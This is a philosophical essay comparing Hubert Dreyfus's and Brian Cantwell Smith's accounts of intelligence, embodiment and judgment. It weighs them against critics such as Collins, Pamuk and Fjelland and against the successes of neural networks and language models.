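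Williams asked in return about simpler organisms, which behave intelligently without sharing in human culture. This was a good question because Dreyfus's chapter on the body could cover a dog, which has skills and needs, but much of the rest of his argument is about parts of human culture such as gifts, traffic rules and horse races.

### Coping against deliberating

Dreyfus's model of intelligence is someone who responds well without having to think, while Smith's is someone who stops to think fairly and carefully. Neither denies that people also do what the other describes. Dreyfus mentions that detectives sort through isolated facts for a living, and that everyone does so in a very unfamiliar place. But he regards this as a special case that depends on being at home in the world the rest of the time.

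Dreyfus writes that when people are at home in the world, the things around them are not a model stored in the mind or brain but "the world itself." Even private memories are in these things, such as the threatening air of a street corner where he was once hurt. He thought Minsky's alternative, in which people know the world only through an internal model, led to a regress, because a complete model would have to include a model of the person, which would have to include that person's model, and so on. Dreyfus accepts that people can form representations but denies that their basic grip on the world consists of them, whereas Smith holds that thinking about the world requires them.

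The USB stick example can help decide between Smith and Dreyfus if we extend it to the blind man's cane. Suppose the trickster replaces the cane with a perfect copy. The man copes as well as before, so his coping can't be what makes the old cane his. If it was his father's, he will still want it back when he learns of the swap. Dreyfus could say that the father is part of what the cane means to him, but the copy has that meaning too until he learns of the swap. Smith seems right that thinking about a particular thing that isn't there requires representation. But his account of the stick doesn't explain how the bettor picks one obituary out of a whole newspaper, and Dreyfus at least describes how that happens.

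Smith and Dreyfus also disagree, less obviously, about what happens when a whole way of seeing things breaks down. Smith says the world is the authority, and a registration scheme that fails to do it justice must be abandoned. Dreyfus relies on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who argued that scientific revolutions change what counts as a fact. Galileo, for example, saw a pendulum where earlier observers had seen a stone struggling to fall on the end of a string. Dreyfus says that during such a change, the two sides have no shared facts to appeal to. Smith agrees that nobody has access to facts free of any scheme, but he still needs the world to be able to overrule a scheme, because otherwise "deferring to reality" would only mean deferring to whatever scheme came next.

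### Does it take a body?

The sociologist Harry Collins accepted much of what Dreyfus said about computers but disputed his reasons. Collins (1996), in *Embedded or embodied?*, reviewed the 1992 edition of Dreyfus's book and found three faults. The one most relevant to the body is that Dreyfus draws a conclusion about individuals from a fact about groups. Human beings as a group have the kind of language and culture they have partly because of their bodies, but it doesn't follow that each member of the group needs a complete, working human body to take part.

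Both sides have argued over the case of Madeleine, a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She had been blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands, so she couldn't read Braille. Other people had read to her all her life, and she spoke fluently and intelligently about a world she had barely handled. Dreyfus pointed out that she still had a body, with an inside and an outside, and feelings of her own. That is true, but it is a much weaker requirement than the skilled body in his 1972 book, which could reach for things and use a cane.

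Collins later wrote that no machine will pass a well-designed Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, unless someone finds a way to embed it in social life. He thought this would take only a minimal body, and that a person could become fluent in talking about surgery without having a surgeon's body. Selinger (2008), in *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, objected that Collins had made Dreyfus's claims about the body more sweeping than they were. Collins answered that if so, he and Dreyfus disagreed less than he had thought. The argument has continued since Dreyfus's death, and Guo (2026), in *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition*, still presents it as one between the body and social practice.

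Smith is closer to Collins here. Owning a USB stick is a social arrangement, and someone like Madeleine could understand that a trickster had taken hers. Collins also faults Dreyfus for exempting science and mathematics from the criticism he applies to the rest of culture. Smith avoids this fault, since his islands are as much a problem for a geographer as for anyone else. But Smith doesn't think being embedded in a society is enough, because a gossip who repeats whatever the neighbors say is embedded and may not care whether any of it is true.

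### A standard that people often miss

This demand for commitment makes Smith's account more concerned with ethics than Dreyfus's. Maya Krishnan (2020), reviewing *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* in the Oxonian Review, places Smith in the tradition of Dreyfus and Haugeland, who also used Heidegger to interpret computing. She adds that Smith's version contains ethical content "whose origin in the source texts is not obvious". She is right. Heidegger joined the Nazi Party in 1933, which suggests that a person can be committed without being ethical.

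Some of Smith's ethics probably comes from Haugeland, who thought that discovering the truth takes integrity and responsibility. That explains why Smith's thinker has to be honest about the coffee cup, but not why judgment should also uphold "the highest principles of justice and humanity", as Smith says elsewhere in the book. For that he appeals to the everyday meaning of "judgment" and to *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. A scrupulous scientist can be cruel, so honesty and justice are separate requirements, and Smith gives much better reasons for honesty.

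Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that the standard is too demanding even for people. She also suspects that people narrow the definition of intelligence as machines improve. In the 1920s, fourteen experts defined it by abilities such as abstract thinking, problem solving and learning, all of which AI now does impressively. Smith's reply to the first objection is again that judgment is an ideal. He adds that people who complain about the state of public debate show they haven't forgotten that ideal.

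Pamuk doesn't find this reassuring. A hospital choosing between a program and a tired doctor needs to know which makes fewer bad mistakes, and the fact that humans aspire to judgment doesn't help much with that. This is a strong objection to using Smith's distinction to decide when to use AI, but a weaker one to the distinction itself, which describes an ideal.

Smith also insisted on the ideal because he feared that people will be so impressed by reckoning that they come to expect only reckoning of one another. This is one of the two things that "terrify" him about AI. Dreyfus ended his chapter on human needs with the same fear in 1972, writing that the real risk was "subintelligent human beings". Pamuk replies that calculation was displacing judgment in politics and administration long before neural networks, so AI may be as much a product of this trend as a cause of it.

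Smith also fears that people will rely on reckoning for tasks that need judgment. Pamuk rightly points out that Smith never says how to tell which tasks those are. Many human jobs may consist largely of reckoning, or may start to look that way once a machine does them well.

Dreyfus's everyday coping can't be called too demanding, since nearly everyone can find their way around a room or recover from an unexpected mouthful of milk. But coping has no ethical content, because a skilled pickpocket also copes well. Dreyfus also offered something like the test that Pamuk wants. In his 1974 letter he wrote that computers succeed where the relevant data come down to a few clearly specifiable alternatives, as in checkers, and fail where anything might turn out to matter. As an example of where they fail, he gave translating "The book is in the pen", which takes some knowledge of the sizes of books,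 fountain pens and playpens. Computers now routinely translate sentences like that, so his test was wrong about at least one very large task.

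## Neural networks and language models: whether a machine could ever do it

Dreyfus's mistake about translation would sink his whole position if he had claimed that no machine could ever understand language. Many readers think he did, and the last chapter of the 1972 book gives them some excuse. In it Dreyfus divides intelligent activity into four areas and lists the kind of program that suits each:

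| Area | Examples | Kind of program |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Decision tree, list search, template |
| Simple formal | Nim, theorems with a mechanical proof procedure | Algorithm |
| Complex formal | Chess, theorems with no mechanical proof procedure | Search with heuristics |
| Nonformal | Riddles, understanding a natural language | None |

For nonformal activities, he writes, it is "impossible in principle to use discrete techniques to reproduce directly adult behavior."

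### What Dreyfus meant by "impossible"

Nearly every word in that sentence limits the claim. "Discrete techniques" are programs that apply rules to separate, context-free pieces of data, and Dreyfus again argues against them from the regress of rules. To interpret the word "knife", a program has to identify whether the setting is a kitchen, an operating room or a fight, and it needs a rule for that too. The regress would stop if some features always meant the same thing, but Dreyfus couldn't find any in human life.

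The words "directly" and "adult" exclude a machine that starts out like a child and learns. Dreyfus calls his target "Athene-like" intelligence, after the goddess who sprang fully grown from Zeus's head. He doubted that a child machine would do better, but said the question went beyond the psychology and computing of the day. He also left room for "nondigital automata" with something like a body. Even his comparison of AI with alchemy allows for eventual success. He points out that physicists did turn lead into gold once they worked on the nucleus instead of the chemistry.

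So Dreyfus's conclusion is conditional. He says that being in a situation the way people are is "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques." The phrase is strange, since what is impossible in principle doesn't usually depend on what anyone could conceive of in 1972, and it's easy to see why Bernard Williams took him to be offering a proof. When Dreyfus protested in The New York Review of Books that he had explicitly denied this, Williams apologized, but added that it was still "very unclear how much he was trying to show." In a letter printed alongside, Haugeland said Williams had himself noted in his review that Dreyfus argued only against an intelligent digital computer, not against intelligent artifacts in general. Haugeland took Dreyfus's deeper point to be that a science of the mind may need a conceptual revolution, a position he called "negative and conjectural"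 so far.

Dreyfus was clearer in 1998, when he wrote in *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language of the computer* that computers that speak our language are "not in principle impossible", but that there were good reasons to doubt that current techniques would produce them. He used the word "chimera" only for the plan to produce them by writing out the human background as information. Dreyfus was much better at explaining why a method had stalled than at predicting when computers would improve. In the same article, he suggested that people might have to learn to write their checks in machine-readable script because computers couldn't read cursive.

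### Tanks in the forest

In the 1972 book, Dreyfus also considered a way around the regress. A digital program might work directly on physical inputs, such as sound waves, without describing the situation as a set of facts. He replied that this would take an "incredibly complex formalism which no one has been able to discover or invent." A large neural network is more or less such a formalism. It is a formula containing billions of numbers that a training procedure found, so nobody had to invent it. It can interpret "knife" by weighing all the surrounding words together, without first needing a rule for recognizing a kitchen.

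The Dreyfus brothers saw early on that neural networks escaped their main objection to symbolic AI. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), they wrote that symbolic AI was failing because it falsely assumed there must be a theory of every domain, while neural networks were "not committed to this or any other philosophical assumption." They still suspected, for a more practical reason, that networks were only getting "a deserved chance to fail."

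The reason was that a network has to generalize from the examples it learned to new cases like them, and examples never fully settle what "like" means. The sequence 2, 4, 8 might continue with 16, if each number doubles, or with 14, if the steps grow by two. People mostly agree on which answer is sensible, and the Dreyfus brothers asked why a network would share that sense.

Dreyfus illustrated the problem in 1992 with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a network to spot tanks hidden among trees, and it did well even on photographs it hadn't seen before, but it failed on a new set. The original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus gives no source and the story may be a legend, but it illustrates his point. Detecting shadows is "just as legitimate as detecting tanks", and only someone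 who knows what the pictures are for would call it a mistake. He added that whoever chooses the training examples supplies the intelligence, and must also notice when changes in the world make the examples out of date.

He had more hope for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. One such program had played hundreds of thousands of games of backgammon against itself and reached the level of a good tournament player. Dreyfus called the approach "a small step in the right direction" and saw two obstacles to going further:

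- A feature may matter only in combination with others, so the program would need statistics on every combination. Thirty yes-or-no features already give more than a billion.
- Backgammon has a winner, but nobody can write a rule that scores each moment of ordinary life.

He concluded that it was reasonable to think engineers could in principle copy the brain's mechanisms, at least for restricted domains, but "highly unlikely" that they would make much progress in the foreseeable future.

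Dreyfus's 2007 paper "Why Heideggerian AI Failed" concedes more. He discusses the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how rabbits recognize smells. On Freeman's account, a sniff puts part of the rabbit's brain into one of several patterns of activity, which reflects what the smell means to the rabbit, such as food, rather than its chemistry. Whenever the rabbit learns a new smell, all the patterns shift a little. The rabbit therefore has no stored facts to search through for the relevant ones. Freeman had programmed this model on a computer, and Dreyfus thought time would tell whether such a program could behave intelligently. In 1972 he had looked to nondigital machines for intelligent behavior. His remaining objection was that things would matter to the program as they do to people only if it included "a model of a body very much like ours", along with our needs, pleasures, pains and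 culture. He said such a program had no chance of being built in the real world.

By the end, Dreyfus thought human-like AI was possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Language models are strong evidence against the second claim. They have no body, and nobody gave them a detailed model of one, yet they generalize much as people do over a huge range of subjects. They learned to do this from what people with bodies have written, the same source of skill that Martin and Williams say Dreyfus overlooked in chess. AI companies also found a substitute for the score that ordinary life lacks, by asking people which of two answers is better and training a network to predict their preference. Dreyfus could fairly reply that people are still supplying the intelligence. But he had said that a learner would need to share human needs, and for many purposes copying the behavior of people who have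 those needs seems to be enough.

### What Smith rules out

Dreyfus objects that the tank network doesn't generalize as we do, and he says people would simply call such a device stupid. Smith would object even if it found every tank, because the tanks would still not matter to it and it would have no way to suspect that its idea of a tank was wrong. But Smith doesn't require a humanlike body. He thinks a creature with quite different needs could have judgment, provided it held itself answerable to the world.

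Smith's negative claim is about approaches to AI. In a passage that Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, he writes that no past or current approach, "nor any I see on the horizon", has begun to wrestle with what developing judgment would involve. Yet he expects that people will soon have to live with "synthetic intelligent creatures of our own (and ultimately their) design." This is limited evidence that he is open to machines having judgment, because he counts reckoning as a kind of intelligence and these creatures might only reckon. Better evidence is his requirement that an understander take itself to be a knower, which he applies to any understander, "human, AI, whatever". It would be odd to set out what an AI must do to understand if he thought no AI could.

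Smith's openness probably comes from his work on computing. He rejects the first premise of the usual argument for impossibility, which holds that computers handle symbols by their shape alone, that understanding concerns what symbols mean, and that therefore no computer understands anything. Rapaport (2010), in his notes *Brian Cantwell Smith on "What Is Computing?"*, summarizes a 2002 paper in which Smith goes through several meanings of "formal", including "independent of meaning", "purely syntactic" and "sharply defined", and denies that computing is formal in any of them. Smith calls real computing "participatory" because computers are part of the world, take input from it and act on it, and some of their symbols refer to things inside the machine itself. For example, a phone's battery reading is about the phone's own battery, and the phone dims its screen in response to the reading.

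Smith also concludes, in Rapaport's summary, that computers, unlike gold, are not a natural kind, and that there can be no theory of computation as such. If that's right, we can infer very little about what something can never do just from its being a computer. Smith may have had other reasons for leaving the possibility open, but this one fits his work over three decades. *On the Origin of Objects* was already a long critique of the formal tradition. According to Penguin Shop's description of *Computational Reflections* (MIT Press, May 2026), computer science has a theory of mechanism but almost completely ignores meaning.

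None of this shows that a machine could have judgment, since the computer writing to the wrong USB stick is also participating in the world. But it does rule out one quick argument that a machine couldn't, the one Dreyfus made. In 1972 he wrote that computers "can only deal with facts", and he derived their limits from that. Smith had no comparable argument that the nature of computers limits what they can do.

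### "Computers are not in the world"

Ragnar Fjelland, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, draws the conclusion that Dreyfus held back from. In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, Fjelland (2020) argues that AI with the generality of human intelligence is impossible in principle, because computers are not in the world. He concedes that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go, handles knowledge that players can't put into words. But he says it does so only in an idealized world like that of mathematics, whereas Dreyfus was talking about the human world.

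Fjelland's main argument is that answering causal questions takes the ability to intervene, which computers lack. During a cholera epidemic in London around 1850, the doctor John Snow noticed that households buying water from one company had 315 deaths per 10,000, against 37 for a rival company. This was only a correlation, but in Fjelland's telling, Snow then intervened by closing a pump he thought was infected, and the epidemic ended.

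He also tried Mitsuku, a chatbot that had five times won an annual prize for the most humanlike program. He asked whose hand he would be holding if he shook Mitsuku's. It answered correctly and called the question dumb, but couldn't explain why it was dumb, as any child could. He concluded that computers cannot pass the Turing test because they have no understanding.

This evidence is out of date. Mitsuku relied mostly on patterns that its author had written by hand, so its failure is little evidence about networks that learn, and current language models can easily explain what is odd about the question. The argument about causes has a similar problem, because a software agent that deletes a line of code to see whether a program stops crashing is intervening, much as Snow did. Fjelland could answer that the agent isn't in the world in Heidegger's sense, with a childhood and a culture. That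 is true, but then the ability to intervene no longer explains the difference. His claim of impossibility is also less absolute than he makes it sound, since he says computers will never have human-like intelligence as long as they don't grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. Smith would reject the slogan itself, because he thinks computers have always been in the world but lack commitment to it.

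### Medals and conversation

Along with his 1957 forecast about chess, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. As *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* recounts, Dreyfus argued in 1965 that such predictions would not come true, and Simon's did not come true within the ten years. Mitchell notes that AI systems have since won gold medals in mathematics competitions.

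Competition problems aren't new theorems, but finding proofs for them belongs in Dreyfus's complex formal area, where he thought machines could succeed in principle but would get stuck in practice. He cited AI's failure "to prove any interesting theorems" as a sign of trouble and recommended that people and machines work together instead. A program called SAM had just solved an open problem in lattice theory, a branch of algebra, with a mathematician choosing the starting formulas and deleting the distracting ones. Dreyfus thought the machine needed the mathematician's sense of relevance. Either the medal-winning systems have a working substitute for that sense, or competition mathematics needs it less than he believed. Either way, he was wrong to say of machine intelligence that "the boundary is near." Their success doesn't refute his argument against explicit rules, because a system that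 learns doesn't depend on anyone writing down rules for finding proofs.

Mathematics suits machines because a proof is either correct or not. Conversation is much closer to ordinary life, and Dreyfus put the understanding of natural language in the nonformal area, for which he listed no suitable kind of program. In his letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that everything people know is "potentially relevant" to making sense of some sentence or other. Language models' fluency in conversation would be hard to explain if they couldn't usually pick out what matters. They still make mistakes, and a lawyer who commented on Mitchell's essay complains of invented case references that attorneys don't bother to check. Even so, fluent conversation is stronger evidence against Dreyfus's critique than the mathematics medals are.

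Neither achievement counts against Smith, and Mitchell classes both as reckoning. Smith wrote that automated reckoning "will transform human existence", so he expected impressive results, although he didn't predict these. But this also means his distinction is of very little use for predicting which tasks machines will manage.

Mitchell adds that however much an AI system has learned, it can't yet deal reliably with what falls outside that learning. She illustrates this with a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street character, visits a museum of everything in the whole wide world and finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Her claim is easier to test, because researchers can give a system problems that its training didn't cover.

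### Has the line moved?

People once admired fast mental arithmetic and skill at chess as signs of genius, and thought less of each once machines could do it. If "judgment" just means whatever machines can't do yet, Smith's claim that they lack it is true by definition and tells us nothing about what they could ever do.

The best reply is that Smith hasn't changed his criterion. He set it out in 2019, before the current chatbots, and long before that Haugeland was complaining that computers don't give a damn. Smith's definition mentions commitment and responsibility but no specific task, so a machine can't meet it just by completing one. Dreyfus is more exposed to the objection because he named tasks, and machines now do many of them. Naming them is partly to his credit, since it let people find out where he was wrong.

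This answers the charge that Smith keeps moving the line, but it gives no way to recognize a machine that has crossed it. Mitchell thinks chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake, though she adds, "At least that's my view." Terry Winograd, who built SHRDLU, is also fairly cautious. In his endorsement on Penguin Random House's page for *Computational Reflections*, he writes that generative AI doesn't represent lived meaning, and that this "limits its suitability" for roles that require understanding and care.

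Smith's conditions suggest what evidence to look for. A proof-checking program can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't confirm that the statement captures what mathematicians meant. Suppose a system found a valid proof, noticed that the statement left out a case people cared about, and refused to claim the result, even though claiming it would have earned the highest score. Suppose it did the same in medicine and law, in situations unlike any in its training, and kept doing so even when this hindered its other goals. That would be good evidence that it was deferring to the world rather than to its score. A skeptic could still call it reckoning about honesty. But if Smith's defenders would say this no matter what the system did, the charge of emptiness would be fair.
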